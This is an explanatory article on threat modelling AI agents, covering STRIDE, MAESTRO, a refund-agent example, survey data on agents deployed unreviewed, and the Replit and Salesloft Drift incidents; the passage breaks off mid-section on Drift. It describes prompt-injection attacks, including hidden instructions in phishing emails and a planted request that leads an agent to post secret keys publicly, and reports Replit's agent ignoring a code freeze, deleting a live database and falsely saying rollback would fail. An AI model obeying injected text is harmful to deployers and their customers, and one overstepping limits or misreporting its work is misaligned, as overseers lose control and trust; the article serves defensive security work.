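# Why organisations deploy AI agents before threat modelling them, and what changes that

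## Threat modelling and what it asks about an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human involvement. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next word. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a database search, a payment or an outgoing email. The organisation that uses an agent is its deployer. A different company, the vendor, often builds the agent.

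Threat modelling is the practice of working out how someone could attack or misuse a system, ideally while the design is still easy to change. The result is a threat model, a written account of what the system does, what could go wrong, and what its owners will do about it. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), written for people who draft web standards, follows the US standards institute NIST in treating threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. Some companies have a secure development lifecycle, a process with required security steps at each stage from design to release and maintenance. Threat modelling normally belongs to the design stage, and Microsoft did much to make it common practice there.

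AI agents often reach production without a threat model. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes the same conversation with every security team, in which developers are shipping agents that browse the web, run code and send email, and the threat models lag behind. Leath makes a scanning tool meant to close that gap, and so is not a disinterested source.

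### Four questions and six kinds of threat

Threat modelling usually follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. A team starts with "What are we working on?" and normally answers with a data flow diagram, which uses boxes for the parts of the system and arrows for the data that moves between them. It also marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The second question, "What can go wrong?", is worded plainly enough for an executive and a programmer to answer together. The third is "What are we going to do about it?", and the team can add a control, drop the feature, accept the risk or transfer it to someone else. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers whether the exercise found real problems and whether it was worth the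 hours.

People often change the opening question, "What are we working on?", to "What are we building?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, objects that this brings in everything the team has already built. The team then ends up endlessly reopening old decisions. "Working on" limits the exercise to the part that is about to change anyway.

To work out what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg compiled at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. These undermine six properties a system should have, respectively authentication, integrity, proof of who did what, confidentiality, availability and authorisation. Shostack recalls that Microsoft used to ask its engineers just to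 brainstorm, and got better results once they had some structure. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the categories overlap, since someone who gains extra privileges can then tamper with data. The categories are therefore more useful for prompting people to think of threats than for classifying them.

### A support agent that can issue refunds

Take a retailer whose customer-support agent reads incoming email, looks up customer records, issues refunds of up to £200 and sends replies. Its data flows look like this:

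1. An email arrives from the internet in the support mailbox.
2. The agent's software joins the text of the email to the company's standing instructions and sends both to a language model, which runs on a vendor's servers.
3. The model's output requests a record. The software fetches it and adds it to the text in front of the model.
4. The model's output may request a refund, which the software passes to the payment system.
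5. The model drafts a reply, and the company's mail server sends it.

One trust boundary lies between the internet and the mailbox, since anyone can write in under any name. Customer data crosses a second on its way to the model vendor, and the reply crosses a third when it leaves under the company's name. A fourth lies between the model's output and the tools, and a team could easily leave it off the diagram because both sit inside the company. By step 4, a stranger's words have helped shape that output. If the email contained a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction, the refund request deserves no more trust than the email.

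With the diagram drawn, the six STRIDE categories give at least one threat each.

| Category | Meaning | What could happen here | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A stranger forges a customer's address and asks for "my" refund | The customer confirms on a logged-in account page before any money moves |
| Tampering | Altering data or code | A customer types instructions into a delivery-notes field, and the agent reads them later as part of the record | The lookup tool returns order number, date and amount, and no free text |
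| Repudiation | Denying an action, honestly or not | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and nobody can show why the company paid it | A log that the agent cannot edit holds the email, the model's full input and output, and every tool call |
| Information disclosure | Showing data to someone with no right to it | An email tells the agent to paste another customer's details into its reply | The lookup tool opens only the confirmed sender's account, and replies go only to the address on record |
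| Denial of service | Using up a resource | Ten thousand emails arrive overnight, run up model charges and crowd out real customers | A limit per sender and a daily spending ceiling |
| Elevation of privilege | Acting without the authority to | Hidden text in an email leads the agent to refund an order that nobody returned | Code outside the model checks the order and the return, and pays only to the original card |

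Attackers already do some of this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual bait for human readers. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends on companies' customer-service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. He forged sender addresses so that chatbots treated his requests as a genuine customer's. He also used a harmless-looking feature, which emails users a transcript of their chat, to send phishing messages to other people from the company's own address. Restricting replies to the address on record would have stopped that trick.

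The £200 refund limit has to be enforced in the payment system, because the model may not follow a line in its instructions that forbids larger refunds. The limit also applies only to individual refunds, so five hundred refunds of £200 would still come to £100,000. With a daily ceiling of £2,000, the agent could issue at most ten refunds of £200 before a person took over. Both limits apply the principle of least privilege, which is to give a user or program only the access its task needs. By the same principle, the agent gets its own login, which can read customer records but not change them. If the team lends it a support manager's login instead, the agent can do everything the manager can.

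Some risk will remain. A real customer may still persuade the agent to refund a real order when the shop's terms do not quite allow it. The retailer might accept that risk because human staff make the same mistake, but it should record the decision in the threat model. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* says readers should be able to tell which threats have been mitigated, transferred or accepted, and which remain.

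Threat modelling an agent might take sixteen hours of staff time, or about two working days. One engineer would spend three hours drawing the diagram and listing what each login permits. That engineer, a support manager, someone from payments and someone who knows security would then meet for two hours, which adds eight hours of staff time. Writing up the results would take three hours, and checking before launch that the controls exist would take two. These figures are guesses, and a team doing this for the first time could easily need double.

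The guess leaves out the work of building the controls. Shostack would also leave it out, because nobody counts fixing bugs as part of the testers' work, and counting it gives threat modelling a reputation for being slow. That is fair as accounting, but the deployer still has to pay for the work. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* says such controls add complexity, slow responses, and take staff time for logging, review and approval. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* says that, in the firm's experience, businesses will not fund the regular monitoring and review of a model's outputs that is commonly recommended.

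### What changes when the software is an agent

Anyone who has threat modelled a web shop would recognise most of that table. The row on hidden instructions would be unfamiliar because of how language models take in text. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces many of the oldest flaws in computing to the mixing of data with commands. In SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that it cannot execute the text.

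Language models have no complete fix for prompt injection, and there may never be one, David C concluded in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. This is because a model predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a component with its own powers that someone without those powers can steer. The designer's job then shifts from filtering out hostile text to asking what an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools, and limiting that with ordinary code.

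He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied crudely, this rule would stop a support agent from issuing any refunds, because the strangers who email it have no power to issue them. But a confirmed customer has a right to a refund on a returned order. If ordinary code works out that entitlement, the agent can trigger only what the customer could have obtained by pressing a button on the website.

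Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter rule from Meta, under which an agent should never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the ability to change things or send messages. The support agent combines all three by design. Requiring a person to approve each refund would not make it comply, because outgoing email also counts. A retailer that deploys the agent anyway has accepted a risk and should record that decision.

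Newer models have made the attack much harder. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. This lower likelihood weakens the gloomier forecasts of 2025, but deployers still need the controls. Someone attacking a support mailbox can send far more than 15 emails at almost no cost, and the deployer may well be running a cheaper model. De Ceukelaire's forged sender addresses also exploited a missing identity check, and a more resistant model doesn't add one.

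An agent can be dangerous even when nothing in its code is broken, so the tools that companies use to scan software for flaws can miss the problem. Snyk built a demonstration agent with two functions, one that reads the logs of failed software builds and one that posts comments on a public page. An attacker hides a request in the description of a proposed code change, asking for all passwords and keys in the logs "for debugging". The agent fetches the logs and posts the keys publicly. Both functions work as intended, with valid logins and well-formed input. The danger comes from combining them in one agent, which a diagram would show as an arrow from a secret store to a public page.

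Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, which makes testing less informative. An attack that works one time in fifty has about a two-in-three chance of failing twenty tests in a row. Microsoft warns against the traditional practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, since a one-in-a-million failure can occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It proposes ranking threats by severity and using their frequency to choose the kind of response. The support agent handles only 300 emails a day, but an error rate of one in a thousand would still mean about two mistakes a week. The log is needed because the model, if asked afterwards why it paid a refund, will produce a plausible explanation that need not be true.

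Leath and Huang think the main problem after launch is drift. A developer adds a tool, or someone rewrites the instructions or adds a plug-in, and the threat model no longer matches the system. Suppose that three months after launch, the team lets the support agent update customers' contact details, a sensible request from the support desk. The control on replies works only if the address on record is reliable. An email can now get the agent to change that address and then send the customer's details to it, so the control no longer works, even though nobody changed it.

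Their remedy is to run Leath's scanner on every change to the code and show developers only the new threats. On a sample agent with five tools, it took about three seconds to map 169 data flows and identify nine threats. The scanner reads only code, so it would not detect a change in the payment system's settings that gave the agent more rights. Leath and Huang have scanned dozens of codebases and report critical findings in every agent that uses tools. This result reflects how people build agents, and perhaps also how the scanner defines "critical".

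### MAESTRO, and whether the older methods suffice

In February 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), which describes a threat-modelling framework for agents called MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, the data it draws on, the framework that connects the model to tools, the servers, the monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users and other agents. Each layer has its own catalogue of threats. A team splits its system into these layers, goes through each catalogue, looks for attacks that move between layers, ranks what it finds, plans controls, and keeps monitoring after launch.

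The most distinctive part is the search for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the servers, reaches a running agent, and plants false data in its store, which corrupts the next version of the model. Going through the layers for the support agent would reveal at least two threats that the STRIDE table left out. A library in the agent's framework could contain malicious code, and the log used to counter the repudiation threat will fill with customers' personal details, which makes it worth stealing.

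Huang regards STRIDE as a good starting point that needs substantial additions, because it does not cover poisoned training data, unpredictable behaviour or several agents acting on one another. An article in Infosecurity Magazine goes further and argues that security teams can no longer rely on methods designed for predictable software. But it still organises the newer frameworks under the four questions, and presents MAESTRO as a way to answer what the team is working on. Even critics still use the four questions, then, and the dispute is mostly about STRIDE.

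Shostack would keep STRIDE for the system as a whole and add a short list for the parts that contain a language model. The list in *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) has eight prompts: prompt injection, hallucination, treating the model as a person, answers nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering, and bias. He rates the effort needed to learn MAESTRO as "very high", but his comparison leaves several of its other qualities unevaluated and he is promoting an alternative, so the rating is weak evidence on its own. His colleague Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, gives a more practical reason to keep the list short. Engineers spend an afternoon on a long catalogue of AI threats, keep finding ones they already had from STRIDE, and lose interest in continuing. If all four people in the support-agent meeting spent such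 an afternoon, the sixteen hours would roughly double.

The security consultancy Bishop Fox sits between the camps. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* works through an agent that books flights. While the agent only fetches data from an internal database, STRIDE is enough, and replacing it with an ordinary program would barely change the threats. Once it buys tickets through outside companies' systems, it acts as a process, a data store and a user all at once, and the layers start to help. The two methods still converge on much the same findings. Bishop Fox's example of an agent that can rewrite the database of travel approvals counts as tampering under STRIDE and as a layer 4 problem under MAESTRO. (Elsewhere in the same piece, excessive permissions come under layer 6, so MAESTRO's categories are no tidier than STRIDE's.)

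For a system like the support agent, the older method seems to find the damaging attacks, provided the team draws the model as a component that outsiders can steer. It does worse with failures that have no attacker, such as a reply that invents a generous returns policy. Shostack's prompts on hallucination and over-reliance cover those with little extra work. MAESTRO looks more worthwhile where several agents hand work to one another. In another of Snyk's demonstrations, one agent queries a customer database, another posts to the messaging service Slack, and a coordinating program picks the route because the request contains the word "slack". Customers' names and balances end up in a public channel, although each agent stays within its own permissions. Few deployers will start with anything so elaborate, and for a single agent with four tools, two days with a whiteboard should be enough.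 The lack of a suitable method is probably not the main reason organisations skip threat modelling.

### Questionnaires, penetration tests and policies

A security review is any check of a system's security before release, with or without a threat model. The questions in surveys, contracts and insurance forms are often about something looser than threat modelling, or something different, and the support agent example shows how much they can miss.

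A questionnaire has the same questions for every system, such as whether the vendor encrypts stored data and whether administrators need a second proof of identity to log in. The retailer could truthfully answer yes to every question and still have an agent that pays refunds to anyone who forges a customer's address, because no standard form includes a question about that specific arrow on the retailer's diagram.

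A penetration test comes closer, since skilled people attack the actual system. But they need something built to attack, they have limited time, and they report the ways in that they happen to find. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* contrasts starting from the architecture with responding to "random" issues from such tests or from compliance checks. A test might well show that the refund tool pays out on a forged email, but it is less likely to prompt anyone to ask whether the agent should be able to read customers' delivery notes at all. The two methods complement each other, and testers can use a good threat model to decide what to attack.

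A policy document sets rules for people, such as that staff must get approval before connecting an agent to customer data, or that no agent may spend more than £200 without sign-off. The retailer needs rules like these, and a policy may even require a threat model for every new agent. But a company can adopt a policy without examining any of its agents, and the retailer's staff couldn't tell from reading theirs that a change to the contact-details tool had undone the control on replies.

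## What surveys show about agents deployed without a security review

The best data on how companies handle the security of AI come from a survey that did not ask about agents. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), part of an annual series of official statistics from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked about AI for the first time. The research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses for it between August and December 2025. It found that 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of doing so and 6% were actively considering it. Across these three groups, only 24% of businesses had specific security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. Another 38% thought they might introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

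Out of 100 typical UK businesses, 31 were using or considering AI, and seven or eight of those (24%) had done something to secure it. That figure probably slightly understates the share among companies already using AI, because it includes companies that were only considering it and had less reason to have rules for it. But even if none of the companies only considering AI had such practices, the share among current users would be only about 30%.

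In the 12 months before the survey, 30% of UK businesses had carried out a cyber security risk assessment, and 13% had commissioned or run a penetration test. Larger businesses were more likely to have done a risk assessment, with 62% of medium businesses and 72% of large ones reporting one. When buying software, 22% of businesses considered security to a large extent, while 38% said it was no major concern because they bought from established companies. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business told Ipsos that its new system for customer records did not support multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity). The interviewee had raised this while the company was introducing the system, "but it still didn't stop us adopting it".

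The figures suggest that AI is getting less attention than older risks, even though 24% is not far below 30%. The 24% covers businesses that use AI, while the 30% covers businesses in general. Larger businesses are more likely to use AI (45% of large ones had adopted some tools) and far more likely to assess risk, so the figure for AI users should be well above 30% if they treat AI like other risks.

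Ipsos drew its businesses at random from a commercial database and called them repeatedly, so the results are more representative than those of an opt-in panel. But the response rate was only 7%, or 13% after Ipsos removed unusable and ineligible records. DSIT also warns in its technical report that companies may give answers that flatter them. Both problems probably push the figures up, because a company that never thinks about security has little reason to spend 24 minutes discussing it. For a result near 30% among all businesses, the margin of error is plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. The question on AI practices went to a smaller group, so its margin is wider, perhaps four points.

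The wording also limits what readers can conclude from the 24%. "AI tools" covered everything from ChatGPT to custom machine learning, and a company could truthfully answer yes if it had told staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot. Ipsos did not ask when the practices began, or whether anyone had checked a particular tool before people started using it.

### Why the World Economic Forum found 64%

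A World Economic Forum survey from the same autumn had much more reassuring results. *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them once. Roughly a third had no process.

The two surveys had very different respondents. Of UK businesses with employees, 81% have fewer than ten. In the smallest firms, Ipsos mostly interviewed owners, chief executives and other senior managers, and only 3% of interviewees worked specifically in IT. The World Economic Forum used 804 responses from senior executives, academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders, who usually work somewhere with a security department. The UK survey found that 72% of large businesses had done a cyber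 risk assessment, so 64% for AI tools among large, security-minded organisations would not be surprising. DSIT's chapter on AI doesn't split the 24% by company size, which would have allowed the most useful comparison.

The surveys also asked different questions. The World Economic Forum asked about a process for assessing AI tools, while Ipsos asked about *specific* practices for AI. A company whose IT department checks all software before purchase could answer yes to the first question but might answer no to the second. A company with a staff rule about chatbots but no checks on new tools would answer no to the first and yes to the second. Neither question measures how often people follow the process. An organisation that reviewed one AI tool and deployed twenty others without review could still count towards the 64%.

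The rise from 37% to 64% also needs careful interpretation because the two years' samples differ. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) drew on 321 qualified respondents, compared with 804 in the newer sample. Suppose 321 of the 804 resembled the earlier group and 37% of them still said yes. Then 82% of the other 483 would have had to say yes to produce the overall figure of 64%. That seems too high for a change of sample to explain the whole rise, so more organisations probably did introduce a process during 2025, though it is hard to say how many more.

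### Surveys of agents, and who pays for them

Survey estimates of how many organisations have AI agents are unreliable. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in May and June 2025. Three quarters said they were piloting, deploying or already using some form of AI agent. A few months later, Ipsos found that only 45% of UK businesses with 250 or more employees had adopted any AI tools, including chatbots. Gartner's figure includes pilots and the UK figure doesn't, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Only 15% of Gartner's respondents were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents.

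Respondents may not agree on what an agent is. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, only 13% of the leaders surveyed said they could easily tell an agent from an assistant or a chatbot. ChapsVision sells AI software, so it has some interest in drawing the distinction, but the problem is real. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, reports that 60% of organisations have agents in production, but some of those agents may be relabelled chatbots.

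Six surveys report the share of organisations that had trouble with their agents, or with AI more broadly. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, commissioned a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, which published MAESTRO, ran two surveys a few months apart, each sponsored by a company that sells agent security. Zenity paid for *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), and Token Security paid for *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). Each sponsor helped write its survey's questionnaire, but the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

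The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran a fourth survey for Cequence Security, which protects applications and agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the results. News reports describe the two most recent surveys but name no sponsor. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes one from October and quotes an executive of the security company Illumio at length. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers one from November by the research firm Vanson Bourne and quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy.

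| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Gravitee | 750 technology executives | A security or privacy incident related to agents, experienced or suspected, in the past year | 88% |
| Zorz | Not named | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An incident related to agents in the past year | 65% |
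| Mascellino, on EMA | Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | An agent exceeding its intended permissions | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | The same 445 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Pogorelec | Not named | Those among 3,600 business decision-makers whose companies had deployed or scaled AI at speed | Security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems | 46% |
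| Mascellino, on EMA | Cequence Security | The same 202 | Out-of-scope action with measurable impact on the organisation | 29% |

The surveys' incident rates range from 29% to 88%, and much of that difference comes from what each survey counted. Gravitee's 88% includes suspected incidents, and its examples include deleting databases without permission as well as acting on outdated or incomplete information, which is a common workplace mistake. EMA's 29% covers only cases with a measurable effect, such as exposed data or lost money.

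EMA's 65% combines the 29% of respondents who reported measurable impact with the 36% who reported a near miss that somebody caught in time, according to TechInformed. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would be about 19% of all organisations. That appears to be a misreading, since 29% and 36% add up to 65%. A near miss may even mean that a control worked. If the refund agent from the earlier example requested £5,000 and the payment system refused, the retailer could truthfully report an out-of-scope action.

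According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of organisations in the survey for Zenity had had agents exceed their intended permissions. In the press release that gives this figure, Zenity's chief executive says that such violations are routine for "9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% of respondents who said that their agents never exceed their permissions. That count would include respondents who answered "rarely" or did not know, and their answers hardly support the word "routine".

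Even similar-sounding questions gave different results. The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys put the share of organisations with an agent incident at 47% and 65%, although both questioned IT and security professionals online, only two to four months apart. Chance alone would rarely produce an 18-point gap between samples of more than 400. Incidents may have risen over the winter, but the wording or the mix of respondents could easily account for the gap. The Zenity figure covers only security incidents, while the Token figure covers any incident related to agents. Everyone who reported an incident in the Token survey said it had a material business impact. In EMA's survey, near misses outnumbered harmful cases, so Token's respondents probably took "incident" to mean something that had already done damage.

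All these percentages are shares of companies, and a company with more agents has more chances of an incident. Shadow AI Watch, a website that tracks unapproved AI use, cites Gravitee's finding that the average organisation manages 37 agents. If each agent independently had a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year, a company with 37 agents would have a 53% chance of at least one. About half of companies could therefore have an incident even if only one agent in fifty caused one. A deployer deciding whether to review its next agent needs the rate per agent, which none of the six surveys provides.

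The surveys' sponsors have a commercial interest in high numbers. Token, which sells a product for finding unknown agents, claims in its press release that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents running. Respondents had reported discovering previously unknown agents in the past year, so those agents were no longer unknown. Gravitee says that more than 1.5 million of about 3 million agents are ungoverned, because 47% are not actively monitored and secured. But 47% of 3 million is about 1.4 million, and an unmonitored agent may still have been reviewed carefully before launch.

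Still, the sponsors did not invent the answers, and some are believable because they reflect badly on the respondents who gave them. Respondents look especially bad when a survey follows a general question with a specific one. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. In the October survey that Zorz describes, 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The World Economic Forum's question about having a process was general. Fewer than 64% might well have said yes to a follow-up about the last AI tool their organisation deployed.

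### How many agents get a review before launch

The most frequently quoted figure is that 14.4% of agents went live with full approval from security and IT. Shadow AI Watch attributes it to Gravitee's *State of AI Agent Security 2026* report, which combines a survey of 750 executives with a separate survey of 919 people in leadership and technical roles. The figure does not appear in Gravitee's press release. According to Shadow AI Watch, the other 85.6% of agents had partial approval, no approval, or approval from teams that did not include security.

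It is unclear how Gravitee's survey of people produced a percentage of agents. Each respondent might have estimated the share of their organisation's agents that had full approval, and Gravitee might have averaged the estimates. Or 14.4% of respondents might have said that *all* their agents had full approval. In the second case, a company that had fully approved 36 of its 37 agents would not count towards the 14.4%, and the true share of approved agents could be far higher. Either way, the figure is weak evidence, and it does not show that 85.6% of agents went unreviewed.

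In a March 2026 poll of 500 people by the accounting firm EY, 52% of AI run by individual departments lacked formal approval, according to State of AI, a site that collects industry statistics. That would leave nearly half with approval, several times Gravitee's figure. The two results may not conflict, because the EY poll covered AI in general and asked about formal approval rather than full approval from security and IT.

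Respondents may not know what share of their company's agents had a security review. In EMA's survey, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, which they would need to work out that share. The missing agents are probably those that a developer or a sales team set up without telling anyone, so estimates of the reviewed share will tend to be too high. The sponsors' interest in alarming numbers would bias the estimates in the opposite direction, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

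The October survey addressed order more directly, and Zorz reports that 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. People tend to agree with survey statements, and "the right safeguards" is vague, so a company that reviewed an agent thoroughly and later found a gap could agree, as could one that did nothing. But the respondents were IT and security decision-makers describing their own organisations, which makes their admission harder to dismiss than a count of incidents.

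There is also evidence that security reviews happen and affect deployments. According to SecureWorld, 67.8% of EMA's respondents had seen a security or governance review directly delay or stop an agent's deployment. Security concerns were also a leading reason for stalled pilots, contributing to 48.5% of them. EMA interprets the delays as friction caused by late governance, but they could also mean that the reviews found problems and someone acted on them. Okta's *Survey* (2026), a study of 150 respondents, likewise argues that enterprises will not automate at the expense of security. Okta sells the identity software it recommends as the remedy, so its results deserve as much caution as the more alarming survey results.

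EMA surveyed companies with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. At companies of that size, reviews before launch seem to be fairly common for some agents and absent for others. The security department often has little say in the final decision. Chief information officers or chief technology officers approved deployments at 54.5% of the organisations, while the head of security had that authority at 15.8%. A head of security without approval power can still carry out a review, but someone else can overrule the findings.

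November's survey of 3,600 managers found similar discomfort at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec reports that 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 87% wanted faster authorisation. Only 26% put deploying AI as quickly as possible among their highest priorities, while 45% put governance and access controls there. Among companies that had moved fast, 25% had lost visibility of, control over or track of agents' permissions. Pogorelec gives no matching figure for slower companies, so the result can't show that speed caused these problems. Similarly, none of the other surveys compares incidents among reviewed agents with incidents among unreviewed ones.

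### Whether anyone wrote a threat model

None of these surveys measures whether a written threat model existed before an agent went live. The closest questions are about policies and governance, and the answers don't show that anyone had examined a particular agent. In the Zenity survey, half of respondents had at least partly documented their governance policies for agents, and 31% had formally adopted one. BetaNews' *Rapid adoption of agentic AI runs ahead of security readiness* covers an earlier EMA study in which 79% of organisations without a written policy on agents had deployed them anyway. Deloitte asked 3,235 business and technology leaders about governance more broadly, and 21% said their organisation had a mature model for governing agents.

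The figures give a rough upper limit on how many organisations routinely produce a threat model before launch. Threat modelling is one way of assessing a tool's security, so organisations that do it routinely should have answered yes to the World Economic Forum. At most about 64% of that unusually well-resourced group, then, were doing so in autumn 2025. The real share is probably much lower, because a vendor questionnaire or a quick check by the IT department would also have counted as a yes. Among UK businesses that use AI, only 24% have any AI security practices, so a share near 64% is very unlikely.

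Ipsos could easily write a better question. It could ask each company with agents whether, before deploying its most recent one, anyone had written down what the agent could access, how someone could misuse it, and what the company had decided to do about each problem. Companies would not need a complete inventory to answer about a single recent agent, and asking for the date on the document would exclude threat models they wrote only after something had gone wrong.

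## Three incidents: Replit, Salesloft Drift and OpenClaw

Three incidents are publicly documented in enough detail to show what the agent could reach and when somebody finally limited it. Surveys can count the companies that had trouble with an agent, but they rarely include these details. Replit's agent deleted a customer's data with no attacker involved. Thieves stole the access tokens that Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, held for its customers. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, spread into workplaces within weeks, while its developers were still working out how people could abuse it.

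### Replit: one database for testing and for live data

On Replit, people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, which writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app this way. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which, according to SaaStr, held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

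Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but it kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed the data. It then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

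Software teams normally keep a production database, which holds live data, apart from a development database, where they can break things safely. Replit used a single database for both, and the agent had direct access to it while building the app. SaaStr accepts some blame because its team never imagined that the two would be the same.

Asking "What are we working on?" would have exposed the problem. If Replit's engineers had drawn the data flows, they would have seen an arrow from the agent to the only database. A customer's diagram would have been less reliable. Lemkin's team might well have drawn two databases, because they believed they had two, and the diagram would have helped only if someone had checked it against the product.

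The freeze had a different weakness, which belongs under "What are we going to do about it?" It existed only as text that the model read, like a line in a support agent's instructions forbidding refunds above £200. SaaStr concluded that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. A login that could change only the development database would have protected the live records whatever the model did.

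Replit introduced the missing control within days. On 20 July its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and that staff had worked over the weekend to start separating the databases. He also promised a refund and a postmortem in the post, which NDTV quotes. By 24 July the separation was in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also improved its rollback system and announced a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing the code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but thought they would not enforce a freeze.

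Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a post by Replit's engineers, explains that sharing one database had made changes simpler, and that Replit later had to automate copying changes between separate development and live databases. With two databases, any change to the structure of one has to reach the other without damaging live data, and many of Replit's customers are not programmers. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for the separation but finds it "a little annoying", and another suggests pointing the live app back at the development database, which would remove the protection that separation gives.

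### Salesloft Drift: the tokens behind the chatbot

Salesloft sells software to sales teams. In 2024 it bought Drift, whose AI chat agent talks to visitors on companies' websites. According to The Record, customers typically connected Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. The connections relied on OAuth tokens, strings of characters that let one service act inside another without a password. A thief who copies a token can often use it as the service would.

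The intrusion began on 22 March 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the Google-owned security company Mandiant. Between March and June the intruder had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code, and downloaded material from several repositories. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens for customers' connections. The thefts from customers' Salesforce records started on 8 August, four and a half months after the intrusion began.

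The thieves copied support cases, account details, user lists and sales records. Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that they then searched this data for passwords and keys to other systems. Support cases can contain passwords because people paste them in when asking for help. Salesloft at first told customers without a Salesforce connection that they were unaffected. On 28 August Google reported that the thieves had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as compromised.

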